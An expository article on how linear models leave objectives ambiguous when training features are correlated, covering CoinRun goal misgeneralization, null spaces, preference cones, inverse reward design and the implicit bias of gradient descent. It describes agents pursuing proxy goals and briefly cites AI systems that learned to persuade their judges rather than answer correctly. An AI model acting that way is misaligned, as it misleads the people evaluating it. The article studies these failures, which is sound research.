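# Linear models of objective ambiguity when training features are correlated

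## Objectives as weights on features

Objective ambiguity arises in machine learning when a system's training examples fit several different objectives equally well. The system can then behave as its designers wished throughout training but pursue something else when conditions change. Linear models are the simplest setting in which to study this problem. A linear model describes a situation by measured properties, or features, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results to get a score. The weights act as an objective because they determine which situations score higher than others. If two features rise and fall together in all the training examples, a learner can shift weight from one to the other without fitting the examples any worse.

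### The coin and the right-hand wall

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed the problem in CoinRun, a platform video game with computer-generated levels. They trained neural networks by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and learns to favor those that earn reward. The CoinRun agent starts at the left, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it ran to the right-hand end and mostly ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them toward a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. It happened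 even in agents trained on 100,000 different levels, all of which had the coin at the right.

These agents have an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate tracked the wrong feature. It was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to it.

A toy version needs only two features, "coin reached" and "right end reached", each equal to +1 for yes and −1 for no. Write an outcome as the vector x = (coin, end) and the objective weights as w = (w_coin, w_end). The score is

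w·x = w_coin × coin + w_end × end.

When the coin is always at the right end, training contains two kinds of outcome: a completed level, (+1, +1), and a failed one, (−1, −1). The weights (1, 0), which count only the coin, score these +1 and −1. The weights (0, 1), which count only the right end, give the same scores, as do (½, ½). If the coin is somewhere else and the agent runs past it to the wall, the outcome is (−1, +1), and the three weightings score it −1, +1 and 0.

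There is some evidence that a weighted sum of features can approximate what a neural network learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, then let each agent choose between pairs of objects in mazes unlike those it had trained in. They gave each object a single score per agent, fitted on three quarters of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Brown and Young then modelled the scores as a weighted sum of colour and shape features, with ten weights per agent that they worked out from its training history. The modelled values had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the measured scores, which is good for a model with ten weights per agent when the network has 4.8 million parameters. Brown and Young point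 out that a linear model suits these mazes because every object combines a colour and a shape, and that other goals may not divide so neatly into features.

The toy model also leaves out the actor. Its linear score describes how a system rates outcomes, but the system's actions can depart from those ratings. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall, yet the agent ran through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. The actor and critic had learned different proxies for the coin.

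### Numbers, labels and choices

Language model training uses three common kinds of signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)*, a textbook, lists value functions, which learn to match a number (the expected reward); outcome reward models, which learn from labels such as "correct" and "incorrect"; and ordinary reward models, which learn from choices between two responses to the same prompt. An ordinary reward model usually ends in a small linear layer that computes a single score w·x, where x is the network's internal description of the response and w is the layer's weights.

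When the signal is a number, the usual measure of error is the squared error, (w·x − target)². In the toy model, subtracting 5 from CoinRun's reward and dividing by 5 makes the targets +1 for a completed level and −1 for a failed one. On a completed level, squared error then penalises a score of 3 as much as a score of −1, because both miss the target by 2.

A label specifies only which side of zero the score should fall on. The margin is the label (+1 or −1) times the score, so it is positive when the score is on the correct side. The logistic loss turns the margin m into a penalty, log(1 + e^(−m)), which keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

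Choices between responses can also be reduced to labels. The standard model takes the probability that a person prefers response A to response B to be σ(w·x_A − w·x_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Since the score is linear, the difference between the two scores equals w·(x_A − x_B), so a choice of A over B is the label +1 on the vector x_A − x_B. Any program that trains a linear classifier can therefore learn from preferences if these differences replace the original examples. Chapelle and Keerthi (2009) use this method to rank web pages in *Efficient algorithms for ranking with SVMs*. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling (2024)* credits Springall with modelling a competitor's ability as a linear combination of features in 1973, and Bockenholt with treating paired comparisons as a special case of logistic regression in 1988.

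In the toy example, choosing a completed level over a failed one gives the difference (+1, +1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2) with label +1. Comparing two completed levels gives (0, 0), from which nothing can be learned, because only features that differ between the options can affect the weights. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) splits the margin on a choice into a core part, from features the preference depends on, and a spurious part, from the rest. The loss depends only on their sum, so a larger spurious part can make up for a smaller core part.

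Gradient descent is the usual way to find the weights. As described in the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions (2021)*, the method starts from some initial weights, computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, takes a step the opposite way, and repeats until the weights hardly change. For a linear score with squared error or logistic loss, any local minimum is also a global minimum, but many different sets of weights may be equally good.

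In the toy example with labels, the weights start at w = (0, 0). On a completed level, the margin is 0 and the logistic loss is log 2, about 0.69. The slope of the loss is −½ for each weight, so a step of size 1 moves the weights to (½, ½), where the margin is 1 and the loss is about 0.31. A failed level gives the same slopes because its features and label both change sign. Learning would stop at (½, ½) with number targets, since these weights match +1 and −1 exactly, but with labels the weights keep growing. Every step raises both weights by the same amount, so training never distinguishes the coin from the right end of the level. Half of the total weight therefore ends up on the right end, which no one meant to reward.

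### Whose feature is spurious?

An intended feature is one the designer wants the score to depend on. A spurious feature correlates with the target in training but should not affect the score. In the toy example, the coin is intended and the right end is spurious, but swapping these labels would not change any training example. A designer who wanted the agent to cross the level would consider the coin spurious.

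CoinRun's program rewards the learner for getting the coin, so anyone who reads the program can tell which objective it specifies. But the learner receives only the rewards on the training levels, and a program that rewarded reaching the right end would have given the same rewards on those levels.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, and nothing in training decides between them. Other neural networks can't be relied on to favour colour too. Brown and Young's maze agents, also convolutional networks (the standard design for images) trained with the same algorithm, tended to follow shape more than colour.

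In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed how machine learning researchers use the term and found that very few papers relied on a formal causal definition. Most judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, held up on new data, resembled what a person would use, or did harm. These standards can conflict. One of their examples is a model that predicted pneumonia from chest X-rays partly by the position of a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image. The token's position differed between hospitals, and although a doctor would call it irrelevant, it helped predict the disease in the hospitals that supplied the images. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is desirable depends on the situation and on what the developer intends.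 For a linear model, this means that no calculation on the training examples alone can label a feature as spurious, so someone has to supply that information.

### Three ways for weights to go wrong

Two features can be correlated to different degrees, and the signal can constrain their weights more or less tightly. This gives three cases that require different mathematics.

| Case | In the toy | Do the training data fix the weights? | What decides the result |
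|---|---|---|---|
| Exact collinearity | The coin is at the right end in every level | No | The starting weights and the learning rule |
| Strong correlation | The coin is elsewhere in a few levels, and the target is a number | Yes, given enough data and training | How much the few levels count, and how long training runs |
| Separable labels | Levels carry only the label "success" or "failure", and some weights get every label right | No, many weightings get every label right | The learner's preference among those weightings |

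Features are collinear when one of them is an exact linear combination of the others on all the training data. In the toy example, the two features are equal on that data, so adding an amount to one weight and subtracting it from the other changes no training score. The null space is the set of all weight changes that leave every training score the same.

The features are no longer collinear once a few levels place the coin away from the right end. Suppose the agent takes a coin mid-level and the episode ends there. The outcome is (+1, −1) and the target is +1. Completed levels require w_coin + w_end = 1 and this one requires w_coin − w_end = 1, so the only exact solution is (1, 0). The data now determine the weights, but only through the rare levels. Examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label form the majority group, and those where it disagrees form the minority group.

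A few exceptions to the correlation can help a lot, but they don't always. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, agents went for it far more reliably. In their maze experiments, an agent that had to find cheese somewhere in the upper right part of a maze kept using location as a guide until that region was fairly large. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid game in which an agent earned reward for apples and never for shields, which only protect against monsters. Training therefore contained the information needed to separate the two goals. But the agent trained in short episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, and in longer ones it kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after most of the monsters were gone.

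Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this worry. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a share α of training levels distinguish the true goal from a proxy. An agent that pursues the proxy then loses at most α in average return. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at a policy that pursues the proxy. Whether it does depends on the learner, which may be why a 2% share of distinguishing levels was enough to make a large difference in CoinRun.

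Labels bring back the ambiguity even when the features are not collinear. Suppose the data keep the rare mid-level coins, but the learner sees only "success" or "failure". The weights (1, 0) give every example a margin of 1. The weights (2, 1) give the majority a margin of 3 and the minority a margin of 1, so they also get every label right, with a third of their weight on the wrong feature. The coin is fully predictive, meaning that it alone gives the right label on every example in training and at test, but a learner may still use other features too. A learner's preference among solutions that fit equally well is its implicit bias. One common bias, toward the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, can favour a spurious feature once the data contain more than these two features. The original toy with labels is both collinear and separable, so a dataset can belong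 to two rows of the table at once.

### A correct reward can still mislead

This can happen without a mistake in the reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the moved coin to illustrate goal misgeneralisation. It distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which the goal that developers give a system is itself a poor proxy for what they want. Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which AI systems that got feedback on their answers learned to persuade the people judging them but became no better at answering correctly.

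An agent's reward can help distinguish misspecification from misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues note that a system with a misspecified reward does something unintended and scores well on that reward, whereas an agent that misgeneralizes scores badly on the reward it was trained on. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order and trained alongside a bot that always knew the order. When paired with a bot that got the order wrong, the agent still followed it and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe the reward as it came in.

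The two faults also need different fixes. If the designer correctly rewards getting the coin in CoinRun, levels with the coin in other places give the learner evidence that reaching the right end is not the objective. If the designer mistakenly rewards reaching the right end, the same levels make the problem worse, because they give the learner evidence that getting the coin earns no reward.

With human preferences, it is harder to tell which fault is present. Raters may actually like longer answers, in which case the signal is at fault and a model that puts weight on length has learned it faithfully. Alternatively, raters may care only about substance, and the better answers happen to be longer. Moya and colleagues assume that the preference depends only on the core features, which would make length a spurious feature and the signal sound. If the better answer is longer in every comparison,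 the data would be the same in both cases.

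## Which weights the training data determine

Suppose the training targets are numbers. Let X be a matrix with one row per training example and one column per feature, and let the vector y hold the targets. Weights w fit the data if Xw = y. If w* fits and v is in the null space of X, meaning that Xv = 0, then X(w* + v) = Xw* + Xv = y, so w* + v also fits. Conversely, if w and w* both fit, then X(w − w*) = 0, so their difference is in the null space. The data therefore determine the weights only up to the addition of a vector in the null space.

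### A coin, a wall and a clock

We can add a third feature to the toy example, the time the agent takes in minutes, and record "coin reached" and "right end reached" as 1 or 0. Training contains three outcomes: the agent gets the coin at the right end after 2 minutes, (1, 1, 2); it does so after 5 minutes, (1, 1, 5); and it gives up after 3 minutes, (0, 0, 3). If the designer gives 10 points for the coin and takes off 1 point per minute, the targets are 8, 5 and −3.

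A null vector (v₁, v₂, v₃) must satisfy v₁ + v₂ + 2v₃ = 0, v₁ + v₂ + 5v₃ = 0 and 3v₃ = 0. The last equation gives v₃ = 0, and then v₂ = −v₁, so the null space is the set of multiples of (1, −1, 0). Adding one of these multiples to the weights shifts weight between the coin and the right end. The last column of the table is a test outcome in which the agent picks up a coin in the middle of a level after 4 minutes.

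| Weights (coin, right end, time) | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 5) | (0, 0, 3) | Moved coin (1, 0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, −1) | 8 | 5 | −3 | 6 |
| (0, 10, −1) | 8 | 5 | −3 | −4 |
| (25, −15, −1) | 8 | 5 | −3 | 21 |

All three weightings fit the training data perfectly, but solutions can differ by any amount in how they score outcomes with the moved coin. In every solution, however, the time weight is −1 and the coin and right-end weights add up to 10. An outcome such as (1, 1, 7) therefore always scores 3, even though no training level took 7 minutes.

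Adding tv to the weights, where v is a null vector of X, changes the score of a test vector z by t(z·v). Every solution therefore gives z the same score exactly when z·v = 0 for every null vector v. The vectors z that meet this condition make up the row space of X, which is the set of all weighted sums of the training rows. Here the row space contains the vectors whose first two entries are equal, so it does not include the moved coin.

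Statisticians call a weighted sum of the unknowns "estimable" when the data determine it in this sense. A theorem in Gilmour's *Theory of Linear Models* (2020) also covers noisy targets, where there may be no weights that fit exactly and the learner minimizes squared error instead. The sum c·w takes the same value in every least-squares solution if and only if c lies in the row space. One of Gilmour's examples models two groups with a shared baseline and an effect for each group. The data determine the difference between the two effects but not either effect alone, because adding a constant to the baseline and subtracting it from both effects leaves the predictions unchanged. In the coin example, the sum of the two weights is estimable but their difference isn't, and the difference determines whether a coin without the wall scores higher than the wall without a coin.

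The textbook chapter *Chapter 16 Gauss-Markov Theory* gives a practical version of the test, which is to find a basis for the null space and check that the vector of interest is orthogonal to each basis vector. The test uses only the features, so a designer can flag inputs on which the score is undetermined before collecting any targets and without deciding which feature is spurious.

Comparing features in pairs isn't enough to find the null space. Williams notes in *Multicollinearity* that a feature can be an exact combination of several others without correlating strongly with any one of them. Family income can be an example when the model also includes each spouse's income. A model with more features than training examples must also have null directions. With 1,000 features and 600 examples, it has at least 400 independent ones, however varied the examples are.

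### When the features almost always agree

A few exceptions to the correlation can remove the null space, but with noisy targets the learner may still estimate the weights badly. O’Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, gives the standard formula for how much the estimate of one weight varies from sample to sample:

variance = (noise variance) / ((1 − R²) × Σx²).

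Σx² is the sum of the feature's squared deviations from its mean, and R² is the share of its variation that the other features account for. The factor 1/(1 − R²) is the variance inflation factor. With two features, R² is the square of their correlation, so a correlation of 0.99 multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50, and makes the typical error of the weight about 7 times as large.

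The toy example shows where the 50 comes from. Suppose that, in the ±1 coding without time, each feature is +1 half the time. A correlation of 0.99 then means that the coin and right-end features differ in 1 outcome out of 200. Among 20,000 outcomes, the learner estimates w_coin + w_end from the 19,900 where the features are equal, and can estimate w_coin − w_end only from the 100 where they differ. Each weight depends on both estimates. Only those 100 outcomes help the learner choose between the coin and the wall, so anything odd about them, such as a fault in how the game scored them, directly affects the weights.

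Williams gives an example with 100 data points and two features whose correlation is 0.95, which gives an inflation factor of 10.26. The features have nearly the same correlation with the target (0.24 and 0.25), but their estimated weights are 0.015 and 0.135, each with a standard error of 0.189. When Williams replaces the two features with their sum, its weight is 0.075 with a standard error of 0.030. The data therefore support a combined effect but barely constrain how to divide it between the features. According to Williams, changing one or two cases could reverse which feature seems to matter. A sample that makes one weight too high also tends to make the other too low.

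Extra examples of the same kind don't lower the correlation, but O’Brien points out that they still lower the variance unless the collinearity is perfect. Going from 100 cases to 397 cuts the variance to a quarter. At a correlation of 0.99, the designer needs about 50 times as many outcomes to get the precision that uncorrelated features would have given. Under exact collinearity, 1 − R² is zero and the variance is infinite whatever the sample size, because more levels with the coin at the right end only repeat equations that the learner already has.

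### Labels and choices leave a cone

When the learner sees labels instead of numbers, the weights that score a given "success" above zero form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a plane through the origin. The weights that agree with a given choice between two responses also form a half-space. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) uses this geometry to fit linear rewards to people's preferences. The weights that agree with every label and choice lie in the overlap of all the half-spaces, which is a cone with flat sides. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no label or choice, so the data constrain only the direction of the weights.

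The cone can be wide even when X has full rank, meaning that the null space contains only zero. If the outcomes (+1, +1) and (+1, −1) are both labelled "success", the weights must satisfy w_coin + w_end > 0 and w_coin − w_end > 0. These conditions are equivalent to w_coin > |w_end|, which holds in a quarter of the plane. With numerical targets, the same two rows allowed only the weights (1, 0).

As long as both features are +1 or −1, the width of the cone doesn't matter, because every weighting in it gives the score the same sign as the coin feature. The width can matter when features take other values. Suppose a later game has many coins and many screens, and one route offers one more coin than another but covers two fewer screens, a difference of (1, −2). With weights (1, 0), this difference scores +1, so the route with the extra coin ranks higher. The weights (3, 2) are also in the cone,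 but with them the difference scores −1, so the longer route ranks higher.

The row-space test has a counterpart for success-or-failure labels. Flipping the sign of every training row labelled "failure" means that all rows should score above zero. If some weights satisfy all the labels, the labels force a test vector to score above zero exactly when it is a sum of multiples of these rows, with no multiplier negative and at least one positive. This follows from Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. For the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the vector (2, 1) qualifies because it equals 1½ × (1, 1) + ½ × (1, −1). The vector (1, −2) would need −½ × (1, 1), so the labels don't determine the sign of its score. Numeric targets determine much more because they also allow negative multipliers.

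Extra copies of the same labels don't narrow the cone, since they only repeat half-spaces the learner already has. The learner needs comparisons that cut the cone in new places. Repetition did help with the noisy numbers in the last example, where it slowly brought the estimate closer to the truth.

### Mistakes carry information

The cone follows from assuming that people always choose the higher-scoring option. If they sometimes choose the lower-scoring one, and do so less often when the gap in scores is larger, the size of the gap can be inferred from how often they do. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) lists what different kinds of feedback imply about a reward. A firm preference gives an inequality, while a known probability of choosing one option gives an equation. Under the logistic choice rule, if an option is chosen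 with probability q, its score minus the other option's score is log(q/(1 − q)).

Suppose people choose as if their weights were (2, 0), and they see many pairs with difference (1, 1) and many with difference (1, −1). They pick the first option about 88% of the time for both kinds of pair, since σ(2) ≈ 0.88. These rates give w_coin + w_end = 2 and w_coin − w_end = 2, whose only solution is (2, 0). The weights (1.5, 0.5) lie in the same cone, but they predict 88% for the first kind of pair and 73% for the second, so enough data will rule them out.

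With only five choices of each kind, there is a 28% chance that all ten go the expected way. If they do, the labels are perfectly separable, and any weights in the cone are possible again.

The general result follows from the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. For logistic labels, it is the sum of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over the examples, where p is the predicted probability of the label +1. Since p(1 − p) is never zero, the loss is flat only along the null space of X. If X has full rank, the loss curves upward in every direction and the weights converge as data accumulate. But p(1 − p) can be very small. It is about 0.1 when the scores differ by 2 and less than 0.00005 when they differ by 10, so people who almost never make mistakes reveal little about the weights beyond the cone.

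Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a theorem of this kind for sequences of choices. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain the behavior of an expert, which may be a person or a program. In their setting, the reward is linear in known features, and the expert takes better actions more often but not always. With a single step and two actions, this reduces to the logistic rule. Two sets of weights produce the same behavior exactly when their difference is a flat direction of the loss, and the flat directions are the same at every setting of the weights. If there are no flat directions, the squared error of the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations.

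### Rewards inferred from behavior

A demonstration by a perfect expert amounts to many choices, each between the route the expert took and one it could have taken instead. Under any weights w consistent with the demonstration, the summed features of the expert's route must score at least as high as those of every alternative. These weights again form a cone, which always includes w = 0, because zero weights make every route equally good.

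*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the remaining ambiguity into two kinds. Representational unidentifiability is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behavior in every environment as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, because only the units and the zero point have changed. The paper also puts the all-zero reward in this category, since no behavior can rule it out. Experimental unidentifiability arises when the learner has seen the expert in too few environments. In the paper's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. Square x may be the only rewarding square, or square y on the way may also give a smaller reward. Both explanations fit this maze equally well, but they predict different behavior in a maze where x is far away and y is close.

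This second kind is the coin problem in another form, and it can be severe. Amin and Singh simulated agents on a grid of 100 squares with a top reward of 10. Even the best single-maze method they tried had an average worst-square error of more than 5. They also prove that if an experimenter can design the environments freely, it is enough to use a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

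Sequences of choices also bring an ambiguity that noise does not remove. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that a learner can identify a reward for states and actions only up to "shaping", however much behavior it observes in one environment. Shaping adds a bonus for being in a state and subtracts the discounted bonus for the next state. An agent that gains 5 points on entering a corridor and loses the equivalent on leaving has no new reason to enter or avoid it. But the amounts cancel only if actions move the agent between states as they did before, so the same bonus can change its behavior in a different environment.

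A linear reward reduces this freedom, because a shaping term can be added only if some combination of the features reproduces it. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a rank condition for two noisy experts who pursue the same reward in environments with different dynamics. The unknowns are the long-run value of each of the S states in the first environment, the same S values in the second, and the d feature weights. Each state-action pair gives one linear equation per environment. If the matrix of these equations has rank 2S + d, the behavior determines the reward exactly. If some combination of the features gives a constant reward, the highest possible rank is 2S + d − 1, and at that rank the behavior determines the reward except for an added constant.

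Rolland and colleagues' example with three features is a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The model has 400 states, which combine the firm's capital with a productivity level that the firm can't influence. Without any restriction on the reward, two experts give a matrix of rank 552, but 799 is needed. No number of experts would be enough, because a variable outside the agent's control always leaves the unrestricted reward ambiguous, as they prove. Once the reward has to be a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the rank is 803 (2 × 400 + 3), and the experts' behavior determines all three weights.

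The theorem assumes that the features are linearly independent over the states and actions. If the coin is at the right end in every state of every environment, this assumption fails and adding experts does not help. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, which the designer has to know from another source.

A learner may not need the exact reward, though. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which every reward that fits two environments leads to optimal behavior in a third. The third environment must not impose any constraint that the first two lacked, which is similar to what the row-space test requires for a single score. In a grid world with wind, they could not identify the reward from any number of experts, but the reward recovered from four experts with different wind patterns was good enough to train an optimal agent for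 a new pattern.

### A written reward as evidence

Designers often write down a reward instead of demonstrating behavior, and that might seem to end the ambiguity. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that it doesn't, because designers choose weights with particular situations in mind. Their method treats the written weights as evidence about the true ones. It assumes that a designer with true weights w picks written weights with a probability proportional to

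exp(β × w·φ),

where φ is the average feature vector that an agent produces in the training environment when it follows the written weights. The constant β expresses how good the designer is at this. From a prior over the true weights, Bayes' rule then gives a posterior, which is a probability for each possible w.

Adding a null direction v to the weights w changes no score in the training environment, so w and w + v make the written weights equally probable. The posterior therefore favors one over the other only as much as the prior did. In the extreme case, a feature never occurs in training, so its column in X contains only zeros and its weight could be anything.

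Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both cases in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. In one version, lava appears only in the test map. In another, two sensors each report the type of terrain and always agree in training, but in the test the first reads lava as grass and the second reads it as the target. A robot that follows the written reward literally may head for the lava. Under the posterior, a reward based on the first sensor is just as likely as one based on the second.

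Averaging over the posterior would discard this knowledge, because the plan with the best average score is the best plan for the average weights. The robot instead samples weight vectors from the posterior and picks the route with the highest worst-case score across the sample. Suppose the candidate weights in the two-feature example, with features coded as ±1, are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A route that reaches only the coin or only the wall has a worst-case score of −1, while a route that reaches both has a worst-case score of +1. The cautious robot in Lavaland likewise goes to the target on which both sensors agree.

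It entered lava less often than the literal robot did, even when the robot had no lava indicator and saw each terrain only as 50 noisy numbers. In that case, the designer had fitted a linear reward to those numbers. Every method did worse when the reward used the output of a terrain classifier, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target before the reward was calculated.

### What caution costs

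Hadfield-Menell and colleagues need a prior, which alone determines the result along null directions. Lazzati and Metelli don't use one. They choose the answer that minimizes the largest possible error over the feasible set, which contains every reward that fits the feedback. If the task is to estimate how much better one policy is than another, this answer is the midpoint between the lowest and highest values the feasible set allows, and its largest possible error is half the distance between them.

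In one example, a simulated person called Alice values three kinds of object on a road, and the learner has six pieces of feedback about her preferences. Her true preference for always steering right over always steering left is 0.39. The feasible set allows values from −0.62 to 1.02, so the cautious estimate is 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. This is half the maximum error of 1.64 for a learner that picks an arbitrary reward from the set. The range still includes zero, so the feedback doesn't determine which of the two Alice prefers.

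The worst case also has to be finite. Lazzati and Metelli keep rewards between 0 and 1. In the example with the clock, the null space is an endless line, so the moved coin's score has no lowest or highest value until someone limits the weights. If the designer rules out negative weights for the coin and the right end, the moved coin scores between −4 and 6. The cautious estimate is then 1, with an error of up to 5.

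Suppose the agent can either collect that coin or stand still for 3 minutes. Standing still scores −3 under every solution, while the coin's worst score is −4, so the cautious agent stands still and gives up a coin worth 6 to a designer who wanted coins.

The zero point of the features also affects such decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if one of two actions has all its features set to zero, a cautious agent takes that action unless the other is better under every weighting in the sample. They tried several zero points, and the average features from training worked best, probably because their test maps resembled the training map. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. They also acknowledge that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold too, and they expect it will have to ask the designer which is which.

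## How least-squares training divides weight between correlated features

When many weightings fit the data equally well, the one the learner ends up with depends on the training method. For gradient descent on squared error, we can identify it with a short argument about the gradient.

### The solution nearest the start

If the loss is half the total squared error, its gradient is Xᵀ(Xw − y). This is the sum of the training rows, each multiplied by its current error, so every gradient step changes w by a linear combination of these rows. A null vector v is orthogonal to every row, so v·w keeps its starting value throughout training.

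Suppose training starts at w₀ and converges to weights w that fit the data exactly. Any other solution has the form w + v, with v in the null space. Since w − w₀ is a sum of rows, it is orthogonal to v, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

‖w + v − w₀‖² = ‖w − w₀‖² + ‖v‖².

Least-squares training ends at the solution closest to its starting weights. If those weights are zero, this is the minimum-norm solution, the shortest weight vector that fits the training data.

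In the example with the clock, the solutions are (c, 10 − c, −1) for any c, and the shortest is (5, 5, −1). Gradient descent from zero therefore gives the coin and the right end 5 points each. After 4 minutes, getting a coin in the middle of the level scores 1, and so does reaching the right end without a coin. The designer's weights would score these outcomes 6 and −4, respectively.

*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits the minimum-norm result to a 1996 work by Engl and colleagues. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) points out that, as long as training converges to an exact fit, the result does not depend on the step size or on whether each step is computed from a random subset of the examples. If training starts at zero, the result also holds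 for the common forms of momentum, which add part of the previous step to the next one.

### Larger features and repeated ones

The coin and the right end share the weight equally because both features have the same size. Suppose instead that the intended feature is ±1, the target equals it, and the spurious feature is always a times as large. The weights fit if w₁ + a·w₂ = 1. The shortest solution must be a multiple of the training row (1, a), so it is

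w₁ = 1/(1 + a²), w₂ = a/(1 + a²).

The spurious feature contributes a·w₂ to the score, or a²/(1 + a²) of the total. With a = 3, the weights are 0.1 and 0.3, and the spurious feature contributes 90% of the score. If its sign flips at test time while the intended feature stays at +1, the score changes from 1 to 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The share depends on a² because a feature three times as large gets a gradient three times as large, and each unit of its weight moves the score three times as far.

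The choice of units can therefore change what a learner relies on. If the spurious feature is a distance that matches the intended feature when given in metres, recording it in centimetres makes a = 100 and raises its share from 50% to 99.99%. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that maximum-margin classifiers also rely more on directions in which the data vary widely. The paper counters this by whitening the data, which rescales them to equal variance in every direction.

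Repeating a spurious feature has the same effect as making it larger. If k spurious features all equal the intended one, the shortest solution gives each of the k + 1 features a weight of 1/(k + 1). Nine spurious copies therefore contribute 90% of the score, as much as one spurious feature three times as large as the intended one. A game could easily produce such copies by recording the end wall, the agent's horizontal position and the fact that the screen has stopped scrolling as separate features, even if nobody decided that the right end matters more than the coin.

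### Other starting points

With two equal features, training keeps the difference w₁ − w₂ at its starting value and changes only the sum. Weights that start at (0, 0.8) end at (0.1, 0.9), and weights that start at (0.8, 0) end at (0.9, 0.1). Suppose a designer first trains the agent's score on a game that rewards reaching the right end, which gives the weights (0, 1), and then retrains it on levels where the coin is always at the right end. The old weights already fit the new data perfectly, so the gradient is zero and retraining doesn't change them. But under logistic loss on separable labels, the direction of the weights eventually stops depending on the starting weights.

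Gradient descent converges to the least-squares solution closest to its starting weights in Euclidean distance, but minimizing a different measure of the weights' size gives a different solution. The table compares three measures for the collinear pair.

| What the rule minimizes | Weights when a = 3 | Spurious share when a = 3 | Score after the flip when a = 3 | Spurious share when a = ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
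| Sum of absolute weights | (0, 0.33) | 100% | −1 | 0% |
| Euclidean length | (0.1, 0.3) | 90% | −0.8 | 10% |
| Largest absolute weight | (0.25, 0.25) | 75% | −0.5 | 25% |

No row is the safest in both cases. Minimizing the sum of absolute weights puts all the weight on the larger feature, which is good only if that feature is the intended one. When the features have equal size, this rule does not determine the split, because every split into non-negative weights gives the same sum. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, note that the lasso, which penalizes this sum, tends to select one of several highly correlated features and ignore the rest, and that it breaks down when the features are identical.

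Some training methods reach such solutions without an explicit penalty. In the mirror descent family, each method has a potential, a function that replaces squared length as the measure of the weights. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that if mirror descent starts where its potential is lowest and fits the data, it ends at the solution with the lowest potential. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) describes the same behavior for the version that uses random samples of the data. One common potential is the entropy Σ(w log w − w), which is lowest when every weight is 1. For a = 3, it leads to weights of about (0.54, 0.15), so the spurious feature carries 46% of the score, and the score stays just above zero after a flip.

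Methods defined by the direction of their steps are less predictable. Gunasekar and colleagues give an example with two training points in which steepest descent under a non-Euclidean norm misses the smallest solution in that norm, even with infinitely small steps. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) proves that, with a single training point, sign descent from zero with suitably shrinking steps reaches a solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. The proof applies to the collinear pair because all its training rows are multiples of (1, a), so sign descent ends at (0.25, 0.25) when a = 3. An idealized version of Muon, a newer optimizer, ends at (0.1, 0.3), as gradient descent does.

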